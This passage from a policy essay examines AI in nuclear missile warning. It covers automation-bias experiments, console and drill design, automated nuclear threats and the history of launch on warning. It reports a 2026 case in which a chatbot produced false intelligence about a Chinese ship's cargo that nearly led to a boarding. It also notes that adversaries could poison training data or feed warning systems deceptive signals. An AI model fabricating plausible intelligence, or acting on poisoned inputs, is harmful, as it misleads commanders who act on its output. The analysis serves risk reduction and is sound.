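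None of this amounts to AI judging whether a nuclear attack is under way. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Scharre and Depp say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continues on AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack.

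Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, went further. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into these systems. That is hard to reconcile with testimony six months earlier, quoted by Hays, in which STRATCOM's commander spoke of "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The intention seems to exist, even if the money and attention are going elsewhere.

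China's army is also trying to buy AI for command, surveillance and targeting, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which examined thousands of the army's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Those requests concern military operations broadly, so they are weak evidence about nuclear warning. Russia's best-known automation is Perimeter, a semi-automatic retaliation system from 1985 that long predates modern machine learning.

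### How AI could give people more time

Supporters argue that AI would help reviewers because satellites, radars and intelligence agencies produce more data than analysts can compare in a few minutes, while software can compare it in seconds. The software could match the heat of a suspected launch against the recorded signatures of known missiles. It could also recognise sunlight, which probably caused the alarm of September 1983, and space debris, which probably caused the one of October 1979. Agahi adds that it could spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor rather than an attack.

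Hays concludes that clearer warning data would leave time for "more robust and longer conferencing among more decision makers" if engineers design the AI well and crews operate it correctly.

AI could save time mainly by shortening the three minutes that warning crews have for their assessment. In an ICBM attack, the longest wait is for the northern radars, and software can't shorten it because those radars can't detect missiles below the horizon. If the assessment took no time, a president who waited for radar confirmation would have seven to ten minutes to decide instead of four to seven. In a submarine attack, the president would have about 3 minutes 40 seconds instead of 40 seconds, a much larger proportional gain.

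But the crew uses those three minutes for its own review. Giving them to the President, who can only ask about the sensors, leaves less time for the people who can inspect them. Human review improves overall only if the software prepares the evidence quickly and the crew still uses its minutes to check it. The Defense Innovation Unit wants contractors to demonstrate "significant speed and accuracy improvements", but neither speed nor accuracy measures how often analysts catch the software's mistakes.

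AI might save far more time by noticing preparations before a launch. Hays imagines a crisis in which Russia disperses its mobile missiles and American satellites detect heat that might mean a launch is coming. A warning at that point could give leaders hours to telephone Moscow or find out more. It would also make officers nervous before any missile had flown. In the earlier crisis-week calculation, raising the estimated chance of an attack from 1% to 10% raised the chance that an alarm was real from 16% to 68%. A mistaken report of preparations could therefore give officers good reason to believe an alarm that they should otherwise probably disbelieve.

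### What happens when false alarms become rare?

Suppose AI removes nine out of ten serious false alarms and never hides a real attack. The benefit depends on what reviewers do with the alarms that remain. At the 1979–80 rate, a system without AI would produce about 27 serious false alarms in ten years. The calculation uses the error rates described earlier, 5% for careful reviewers and 80% for rushed ones.

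| System | Serious false alarms in ten years | Share that reviewers endorse | Number endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 27 | 5% | 1.3 |
| AI, with reviewers as careful as before | 2.7 | 5% | 0.1 |
| AI, with much weaker review | 2.7 | 50% | 1.3 |
| AI, with rushed reviewers | 2.7 | 80% | 2.1 |

The reviewers would have to become ten times worse to cancel the benefit. There are two reasons to expect some decline. The false alarms that get past the software will be the ones that look most like an attack, so they will be harder for people to recognise too. People who see only a few alarms, most of them convincing, also have less practice at rejecting them. Dixon's students responded much faster to a perfect aid, probably because they no longer stopped to check.

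Nobody has measured how much the performance of missile-warning crews would decline, and a tenfold decline would be large. In calm times, a good filter would probably reduce the danger. The weaker review in the last two rows seems more plausible in a crisis, when officers already half expect an attack.

### Why a warning system is hard to teach

Engineers can train software to detect launches because countries regularly test missiles and launch satellites. But nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers have no real examples of the event the system would most need to recognise. According to Agahi, software may detect a launch reliably but lack the political and military context needed to decide whether it is a threat.

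Engineers would have to fill the gap with simulated attacks, but software trained on them might well have mistaken the test data of November 1979 for a real attack and reported it with high confidence, because the data would have closely resembled the attacks it was trained on.

A machine-learning system can also fail on inputs unlike its training examples, much as the Thule radar failed because its designers hadn't accounted for the moon. More data reduces this risk but can't remove it, because engineers don't know which examples are missing. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning, so a better version of the system would still have them.

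An enemy could also supply misleading inputs on purpose. Hays warns that an attacker might corrupt the training data or feed the system deceptive signals. Shanahan also warns of faked recordings of leaders and disinformation aimed at the indicators that analysts watch for signs of war. A nuclear rival would have little reason to fake its own attack and invite retaliation, so it would more likely use these methods to hide a real attack. A third country or a terrorist group might have a motive to fake an attack.

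Fusing the sensor data creates a problem that better training would not solve. The two-sensor check is valuable because satellites and radars fail for different reasons. If software merges both readings into a single score, the officer can't see whether they agreed or one outweighed the other. Because all the evidence passes through the software, a flaw in it could also distort the satellite and radar evidence together, and even an occasional shared error removes most of the benefit of a second sensor. Hays therefore insists that AI must preserve corroboration from independent sensors, which in practice means leaving the separate readings on the screen.

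### June 1980 with a coherent display

The officers on duty on 3 June 1980 had three reasons to disbelieve their screens: the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts had different numbers. The effect of AI on those reasons would have depended on where engineers had put it in the warning system.

AI would have made little difference at NORAD. Even if an AI system had correctly ruled out an attack, the faulty chip could still have corrupted its outgoing message.

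AI might have helped a great deal at Strategic Air Command. Software that compared NORAD's messages with SAC's direct sensor data could have flagged within seconds that the sensors had detected none of the 200 reported missiles, and that a real attack doesn't jump from two missiles to 200 and then vanish. It might have reported a probable transmission fault before anyone started an engine. The officers soon reached the same conclusion themselves, but having that explanation sooner might have shortened the alert.

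The outcome could have been much worse if the software had received only the corrupted messages and had to produce the most likely account of them. It might have treated the blank screens as gaps in the data and reported a submarine attack followed by 2,020 ICBMs, a sequence that resembles the "pindown" attack that worried the McDonnell Douglas engineers. The officers would then have lost the illogical pattern as a clue, and also the conflicting numbers if every command post had received the same assessment.

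The absence of sensor detections would have been the only remaining sign that the warning was false. That absence was enough to expose the equally coherent false attack of November 1979, but only because officers had direct sensor feeds. If an AI display had replaced those feeds, officers would have had a plausible story and no way to check it. The confusion of June 1980 gave the people on duty useful information, which software designed to tidy up data could remove.

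### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In 2026, a language model produced a plausible but false account for the American military, though not about missiles. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

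The sequence comes from Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, which summarises CNN's account:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
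4. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is speculation, since nobody boarded the ship and nobody knows how China would have responded. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the other published accounts repeat its reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going.

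Human reviewers eventually caught the error, but only after several others had missed it. The analyst reviewed the chatbot's answer first and was best placed to catch the mistake, with the source material also to hand. The commanders then received a document in the usual format, which gave them no obvious reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied its main finding. The officials who caught the error did so by checking the evidence behind the report. It isn't known what prompted them to check, so they may have been following careful procedure or may have been lucky. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services had no common guidelines for catching them.

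This case involved intelligence analysis, and everyone had far more time than a missile warning allows. Organising aircraft and a boarding party takes at least hours, and the ship could not have reached an American city in 30 minutes. People still acted on the report before checking it. A president on a warning call would have a few minutes and no access to the underlying evidence.

A report like this could also affect a missile warning without entering the warning system. If it persuaded leaders on Monday that an attack was coming, they would be more likely to believe a false alarm on Wednesday. A chatbot's mistake could even help produce a high-confidence assessment under the NORAD practice Blair described, in which intelligence could stand in for a second sensor. The officers on the call would have no time to ask how an analyst had written a report several days earlier.

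### Where the specialists differ

Shanahan had described this indirect route months before the incident. He thinks AI will almost certainly enter the intelligence, surveillance and planning systems around NC3, and he worries that leaders won't know it is shaping what they see. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The ship incident supports such a rule, because a note about the chatbot might have prompted someone to check the cargo before the aircraft took off.

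Scharre and Depp are less alarmed. They argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks, and in 2026 they saw modest progress towards agreement on human control. Their finding that nuclear AI is a low priority partly supports Shanahan, because the Pentagon is concentrating instead on planning and intelligence analysis, the fields from which he expects errors to spread. It used AI for both in the war with Iran.

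Hays is the most hopeful about AI in warning, but with conditions. He puts resilience ahead of speed, wants systems that can explain their assessments, and argues that nominal human oversight often fails under time pressure. He rates automated threat assessment by opaque models as high risk, software that filters information for leaders as medium, and monitoring sensors and flagging anomalies as low. That last rating seems too low for a crisis, when NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as evidence of an attack. Software that wrongly reported a healthy satellite as broken could then make war seem more likely.

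Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, doubts that the question has a general answer. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) points out that different nuclear functions need different kinds of AI, and that adding AI doesn't necessarily improve or harm any of them. His view is sensible and fits the June 1980 example, where the same software could have ended the confusion or hidden it, depending on which data it received.

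Lin's earlier work with the psychologist Paul Slovic concerns the person who receives the warning. *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (Slovic and Lin, 2020) applies research on the limits of human thinking to decisions about nuclear weapons. One limit is psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. Another is the prominence effect, in which one goal that is easy to defend, such as national security, crowds out the rest. A perfect warning system would correct neither, so on their view a president could receive an accurate assessment and still decide badly.

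Slovic has since added AI to the argument, warning in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that AI deceptions and the mind's own deceptions could together make nuclear war inevitable unless countries eliminate the weapons. "Inevitable" goes well beyond the evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because a convincing fake can spread in minutes and may take hours to disprove. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes the opposite view of AI, but it too attributes much of the danger to human decisions.

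Shanahan also raises the risk that AI could weaken reviewers even if the warning system stayed the same. If AI made it possible to track submarines reliably, a country could no longer count on them to survive a first strike. Waiting out an uncertain warning would then be much riskier, and even a careful reviewer with good evidence would feel far more pressure to launch.

### Why a state might want no reviewer at all

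A government might deliberately give up human judgement to make its threats more believable, although everyone quoted so far treats losing it as a danger to avoid.

The familiar reason for automation is defensive, as it was for Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe Perimeter as passing launch authority to a lower-level officer if communication with the leaders failed. They note that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have called for the United States to build its own version. ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI* argues that the United States doesn't need an automated chain of command but that Russia does.

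Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz are more concerned about offensive uses. A threat against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out would bring devastating retaliation, so the opponent can reasonably expect the leader to back down. The long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons makes the threat harder still to believe. But if a computer will launch even after the leader has changed their mind, the opponent can no longer count on the leader backing down.

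Schwartz and Horowitz tested how members of the British public and members of Parliament respond to automated nuclear threats. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its defence. They report that automating the threat made it more credible and made people more willing to back down. But according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the study behind their article, the members of Parliament found automated threats more effective than ordinary ones but not significantly more credible. Any explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, worked better on them than an ambiguous one.

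The politicians' answers matter more because politicians have more influence on what a government does, and the study concludes that the incentives to automate are "somewhat limited". A survey also can't reproduce the fear, secret intelligence and pressure from allies that come with a real invasion. Still, even a small advantage might tempt a government that was losing a war.

Such a threat works because the opponent believes nobody can stop the launch. A human veto would weaken it, so a government using automation this way would have a reason to remove the reviewer, or at least to convince its opponent that it had. It could bluff, because outsiders can't easily inspect the software that controls another country's missiles. But if it really had removed the reviewer, nobody would be there to question a false alarm like the one Petrov faced.

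## What helps a crew keep its own judgement?

A government that wants its crews to be able to stop a false alarm can improve their consoles, procedures and training. The best-documented changes are the ones NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC) made after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

### The repairs after 1979 and 1980

Most of the repairs that Hart and Goldwater describe gave officers better evidence.

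| Repair | How it works | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test site | Engineers test software on computers with no electrical connection to the live system | Simulated attacks stay off the crews' screens |
| New line-check message | The routine message reports only the state of the line, with no space for a missile count | A failing chip can't turn zeros into missiles |
| Display of outgoing messages | NORAD's staff see what they are sending, and an alarm sounds if a message contains missile numbers | NORAD can recognise its own false warning |
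| Comparison at SAC | The duty officer compares NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers | A false message alone no longer starts the engines |

The test site began operating in September 1980. Approvals normally took 12 to 18 months, but officials completed them in under two. NORAD's earlier request had failed for lack of money, so the obstacle was probably low priority rather than engineering.

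Only the comparison at SAC takes time during an alarm, and bombers have just a few minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater called the comparison an interim change that applied "under most conditions", but did not name the exceptions. If a crisis was one of them, officers would lose this check when a false alarm was most dangerous.

The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the repairs and concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that they should prevent failures like those of November 1979 and June 1980. But a sensor could still report a launch by mistake, as the Mount Hebo radar did in October 1979, because no system can cover every exception.

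In 1985 GAO reported that the false events "have not stopped". It also found that NORAD's computers and those at other command posts did not process data identically. In June 1980, conflicting missile counts had helped officers recognise a fault, but such a conflict is weaker evidence of a fault if the computers sometimes disagree when they are working properly.

### What should the console show?

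Showing the satellite and radar evidence separately should help a crew notice when the two conflict, but an experiment on a much more ordinary task suggests that people may not use the information that way.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw photographs, technical details and an AI verdict based on both. Half also saw one AI verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the technical details. These participants followed correct advice more often than the others (74.7% vs 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% vs 41.9%).

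People in the study treated agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict had no detectable effect on people's decisions.

Agreement between a satellite and a radar is much better evidence, provided the two are independent. Disagreements that go unused are more worrying, because a satellite alarm with no matching radar track should make a crew suspicious. Mishra and colleagues suggest stating what a disagreement means for the system's reliability. A warning console could show the time by which radar should have detected the reported missiles, and indicate when that time passes without a detection. The crew could use this evidence at a glance.

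A longer explanation might help a crew less than a shorter one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

Another option is a graded alarm, which shows how uncertain the warning is. Buçinca and colleagues tested a simple version in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a picture of a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Adding the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure made no significant difference compared with showing only its suggestion and an explanation.

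People with relevant training may make better use of information about how thoroughly an adviser has been tested. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification task. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. The description made little difference to how often members of the public changed theirs.

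A confidence grade can still mislead, as NORAD's repeated "high confidence" did during the Mount Hebo alarm. A grade based on which sensors have reported and whether they are working would be safer than one based on a single percentage. Even then, a real ICBM attack would start with a low grade, because the satellites detect it many minutes before the northern radars do. A crew that waited for a higher grade would use up much of the President's time to decide.

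### Looking before the machine answers

Crews could also record their own assessment before they see the computer's. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have already seen. Estimates were scored from 0, equal to that number (the anchor), to 1, equal to the true value. The average score was 0.51 for people who saw the anchor before the background information and 0.68 for those who saw it afterwards.

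Forming an opinion first doesn't stop an automated system from influencing people. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates and then saw an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and the effect was stronger under time stress. Moving towards good advice is sensible, but a crew that gave a false alarm half the weight would still badly overestimate the chance of an attack.

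Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach along with two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt automatic acceptance of advice. Participants either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to ask for it. The three designs gave similar results, so the table combines them.

| Condition | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
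|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| AI suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forced reflection | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing people to reflect helped when the AI was wrong, but people who had never seen its suggestion still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. For missile warning, the cases where the AI was wrong matter more than overall accuracy, because nearly every alarm in peacetime is false.

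Not every study finds this benefit. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective designs tend to frustrate people, and that too much disruption can add to their mental load.

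The console could hold back the computer's classification until the operator had examined the readings and entered a judgement. The crew can't form an opinion before the alarm sounds, because the alarm is what makes them look, but that first signal could mean only "check this". A 30-second delay would use a sixth of the crew's three minutes. If the delay were added to those three minutes in a submarine attack, the President would have ten seconds after radar confirmation instead of 40.

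Commanders may also switch off such a check when they most need it. The regional warning branch's rules already let them do this with the two-action safeguard on reports.

### Training on failures

Warning people that a machine can fail is less effective than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that detected and diagnosed faults. They told all the students that the aid might fail, but for only half of them did it miss two of the ten faults during training.

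In the later test, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had experienced failures, 18% overlooked that fault, compared with 80% of those who had only heard about them. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 18% of the first group and 22% of the second overlooked it, so the second group had apparently learned from a single real failure.

The training didn't help with a different kind of failure, in which the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Seventy-four percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so access to good evidence was not enough for them, as it was not for the crew of the USS Vincennes.

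Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. A missile-warning course would therefore need to include false attacks, missed launches, broken sensors and corrupted messages.

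These were small experiments on students, and what they learned may not last. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Reducing it would be a fairer aim, given how many more students noticed the first missed fault. Training takes no time during an alarm, and it directly targets accuracy, the condition that a better display or a longer deadline can't guarantee.

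### Giving the crew something other than yes or no

An officer who suspects a fault needs a recognised way to act on the suspicion. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* notes that Patriot operators in 2003 followed the system's classifications even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. In June 1980 the checklist had no entry for a computer behaving strangely.

A "data not trusted" option would strengthen the reviewing officer's power to refuse, because the officer would not have to declare that no attack was under way. Choosing it would stop escalation based on the suspect feed, tell the other command posts to use their direct sensor data, and leave harmless precautions in place.

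Bayes' rule supports this middle answer. In the earlier crisis-week example, the alarm raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 16%. If officers find that a faulty computer produced the alarm at random, the alarm is no longer evidence, so their estimate should return to 1%, not fall to zero. But an enemy might cause such a fault in order to hide a real attack, so the option should apply to only one feed at a time and lapse if an independent sensor detects a launch.

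Precautions also need to be clearly separate from attack orders. Hart and Goldwater stressed that starting bomber engines did not automatically lead to an attack mission, because senior leaders had to take many more steps first. The Patriot launchers of 2003 had no such separation in automatic mode. A "ready" order should not be able to fire anything in any mode, and a precaution should end at a set time unless someone renews it. A time limit might have shortened SAC's alert on 3 June 1980, though it could also bring crews back too early in a real attack.

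Officers may still not use these options if they expect punishment. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. But under the regional warning branch's rules, missing a missile is the worse mistake.

Social pressure has a similar effect higher up the chain of command. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis whose participants included military advisers and behavioural scientists. They said that objecting after a group had reached a provisional consensus harmed a person's standing, and that leaders might fear looking hesitant. These are impressions from a workshop rather than measurements, but they fit the silence of the captain of the USS Sides.

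A fair rule would judge an officer's refusal or endorsement of a warning by what the officer knew at the time, whatever happened afterwards. It shouldn't remove accountability altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

### When is a second person worth having?

Two people at one display can make the same mistake for the same reason. In Skitka's experiment, pairs who shared a screen did no better than individuals. The table shows why separate evidence matters, using the earlier 1,000 crisis-week alarms, of which 164 are real. Each reviewer misjudges 5% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, and both must endorse a warning before it goes further. Reviewers at the same display share nine out of ten of their mistakes.

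| Arrangement | False alarms endorsed, of 836 | Real warnings refused, of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 42 | 8 |
| Two reviewers at the same display | 38 | 9 |
| Two reviewers with separate evidence | 2 | 16 |

A second reviewer who sees the same display stops only four more false alarms. A second reviewer with independent evidence stops 40 more, but the pair also reject twice as many real warnings as a single reviewer. They need time to compare their answers, which they should record before they talk so that the more senior or confident person doesn't decide for both.

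Hart and Goldwater applied the same principle to whole commands, recommending that the command judging whether an attack was real stay separate from the one responding to it. Nobody they asked disagreed, though they found little or no formal study of the question. If Blair is right that STRATCOM now runs its own notification channel, that separation has weakened.

### What should a drill measure?

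A useful drill would mix false and true warnings and record four things:

1. The share of false warnings the crew rejects.
2. The share of true warnings it accepts.
3. The time it takes to reach each answer.
4. The time before forces stand down after a false warning.

The last figure would have exposed the main problem of 3 June 1980, the long alert after the officers had reached the right answer.

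A few drills are enough to identify a crew that reviews warnings very poorly. A rushed reviewer who endorses 80% of false alarms would reject five in a row only about once in 3,000 tries, while a careful one who endorses 5% would do so 77% of the time. Showing that a crew is good takes much longer. To show with 95% confidence that it endorses fewer than 5% of false alarms, a crew would have to reject 59 in a row, which would take almost five years at one drill a month. Commanders could pool results from several crews, but might then overlook a weak one.

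Surprise drills are difficult to run safely. Crews who believe a drill is real may alert other forces, and in November 1979 simulated data on the live system led to such an alert. But if they know it is a drill, they know there is no attack. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that they are in a test, on isolated equipment, but not whether the scenario contains a real attack, a false one or a fault. Some scenarios should present the same sensor data once in a calm week and once in a crisis, to show how much the news changes the crew's answer. The isolated setting can't reproduce the fear of a real alarm, so the scores will probably be too high.

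Leaders need drills as well. In Pogrebna and Paul's workshop, groups went through the same crisis three times, first without disruptive technology, then with deepfakes and other disruptions, and finally with added warnings about where bias might enter. Participants tended to accept the AI's output when it matched their views and set it aside when it didn't. The workshop did not measure whether the warnings improved decisions.

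Fail-safe reviews examine the rest of the system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) defines them as comprehensive, independent, periodic reviews meant to protect nuclear systems as well as possible against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The group, which campaigns to reduce nuclear risks, wants all nuclear-armed states to extend these reviews to AI. It warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that a system behaves as its designers intended or that engineers can test it adequately.

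Such a review could trace a sensor reading to the President's briefing and find every point where a single fault could corrupt both halves of the two-sensor check. It could also time each step and check that a refusal stops the process. But somebody has to follow up on the findings. In 1985 GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting the quarterly reports on NORAD's modernisation that Congress had recommended.

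### Would a sceptical crew miss a real attack?

Crews that practise rejecting false alarms might also reject a true one. The used-car experiment shows how this could happen. Participants overrode correct advice in about 21% of all trials and overrode wrong advice in about 10% of all trials, because the AI was right three times out of four. Simply encouraging them to override it more often would probably have made their decisions worse.

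The objection is weaker for missile warnings in calm times, when almost every alarm is false, but it becomes stronger in a crisis. Suppose training makes the single reviewer in the table more sceptical, and the reviewer now endorses 2% of false alarms instead of 5% but refuses 15% of real ones. Over the same 1,000 alarms, the reviewer would endorse 25 fewer false alarms and refuse 16 more real ones.

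There is some evidence that training can help people reject wrong advice without making them reject correct advice more often. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public, while the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often. The comparison can't prove that military training made the difference, and the researchers surveyed the cadets three years after the public. In Bahner's experiment, students who had seen the aid fail were better at noticing real faults because they had learned to check the system themselves rather than disbelieve every alarm.

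The hardest case, which Hart and Goldwater raised in 1980, is a real attack that begins while officers are still dealing with erroneous data. Drills should include this case, and a crew should pass only if it rejects the bad data and still recognises the attack.

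## Can the deadline itself be moved?

Better consoles and drills help a crew use the available minutes, but they don't give it more time. The deadline exists because an attack could destroy the missiles in their silos, kill the leaders, or cut the leaders' links to the forces.

Chambers and colleagues note that submarines and bombers can move out of danger, but the only way to save a silo missile is to fire it. Blair puts the American silo force at up to 400 missiles, each now carrying one warhead.

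The threat to the leaders creates a separate deadline. A president who expects to die, or to lose contact with the submarines, has a reason to order a launch early even if the country has no silo missiles.

### How launch on warning entered the American war plan

Records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that American officials argued about launch on warning for twenty years before it became part of the war plan. In 1959 the MIT professor Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that infrared warning would let the United States fire its missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. National Security Council planners objected that missiles, unlike bombers, can't be recalled. They doubted that any warning system would be reliable enough for an irreversible decision.

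Defense Secretary McNamara seems to have agreed. A witness later recalled that McNamara was furious when an Air Force general used launch on warning to justify buying warning satellites. McNamara reportedly said the country would never launch on warning under Kennedy, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. The story is second-hand, and his 1961 assurance that 15 minutes' warning was enough suggests otherwise.

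In 1969 senators who opposed missile defences, including Albert Gore Sr., suggested launching on warning as another way to save the silo missiles. Nixon's White House wanted to dismiss this as "dangerous and irresponsible". According to a staff briefing, half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, but the new warning satellites might produce only about one false alarm a year. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran hawk, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but conceded that the vulnerability of the silos might force the country into it anyway.

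Launch crews were soon practising launch on warning. Blair recalls rehearsing it a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. In 1975 President Gerald Ford's advisers preferred to leave Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, and the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, saw no disadvantage in appearing "irrational to the Soviets".

Pentagon analysts had doubts in 1978 about launching missiles under attack. They thought a credible option to do so might deter an attack, but wrote that although a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". If nobody could reach the President, authority would have to pass almost at once to a successor who already understood the warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown nevertheless supported the option, and a plan to launch only the Minuteman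 missiles under attack took effect on 1 October 1979.

Two days later the Mount Hebo radar reported a submarine missile that didn't exist, and Odom was one of the people on the call. He urged Brzezinski to get the new option withdrawn, for three reasons:

1. The warning system was not good enough to show that the silos were under attack.
2. The planned targets included Soviet silos that would already be empty.
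3. If the President ordered a larger attack minutes later, explosions from the first wave would destroy many of the second wave's warheads as they arrived.

His memo probably went no further than Brzezinski. During the 1980s planners widened the option to include bombers and submarine missiles, although a Pentagon report in mid-1981 had found it unlikely to work. In one scenario, attacks on the command system began just three and a half minutes after the first submarine missile was launched. No combination of equipment and procedures could make it possible to assess the attack, decide and give the order in that time.

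### Does the United States rely on it?

President Reagan signed a directive under which the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues wrote that under several administrations the United States had similarly kept the option to launch on warning without relying on it to deter an attack. That description may be out of date, because the Trump administration has since turned to new guidance, which the Arms Control Association covers in *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026).

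The United States clearly has the capability to launch missiles before an incoming attack lands. Blair wrote in 2018 that all 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the President's order. Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation envoy, reports in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010) that a STRATCOM spokesman confirmed in 2009 that much of the force could launch before enemy warheads landed. Ford argues that critics and officials often talk past each other because critics describe the capability and officials describe the doctrine. That seems right, but on a warning call the capability matters more because it gives the President the choice of launching before the warheads land.

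As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks", and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Neither changed the alert posture in office.

### Russia's posture and the Perimeter system

Soviet officials talked about launching on warning before their forces could do it well. In the Nixon years the Soviet analyst Georgy Arbatov told an American official that neither side would wait for an attack to land and that each would "simply empty out its silos". Under Carter, American intelligence estimated that up to 70% of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about three minutes. By Ford's account, the Soviet Union first showed in 1982 that it could launch an ICBM on warning, and by 1988 it had practised launching a sizeable force that way.

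Specialists disagree about whether Moscow ever planned to use this ability. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy, while Podvig has argued that the Soviet Union had no such posture. The National Security Archive considers remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 strong evidence that Russia now plans to counterstrike on warning. Russia's published deterrence principles also support this view, since they list reliable data on a missile launch against Russia among the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons, but they don't commit it to retaliating before the warheads land.

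Perimeter, the semi-automatic retaliation system, is supposed to have reduced the pressure to launch early by ensuring retaliation even if the leaders died. Its secrecy fits this explanation, because a system the enemy doesn't know about can't deter an attack but can still reassure the leaders who rely on it.

But the explanation comes largely from former Soviet officers speaking after the Cold War, and outsiders can't easily check it. Accounts differ even on whether the system is fully automatic, as popular descriptions of a "dead hand" claim, or keeps a person in the loop, as Lewis and Tertrais say. Soviet behaviour after 1985 is better evidence. If Ford's dates are right, the Soviet Union finished its warning satellites and practised launching on warning after Perimeter had entered service. Perimeter may have made leaders more willing to wait, but they evidently kept the option of launching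 early.

### China's move towards launching on warning

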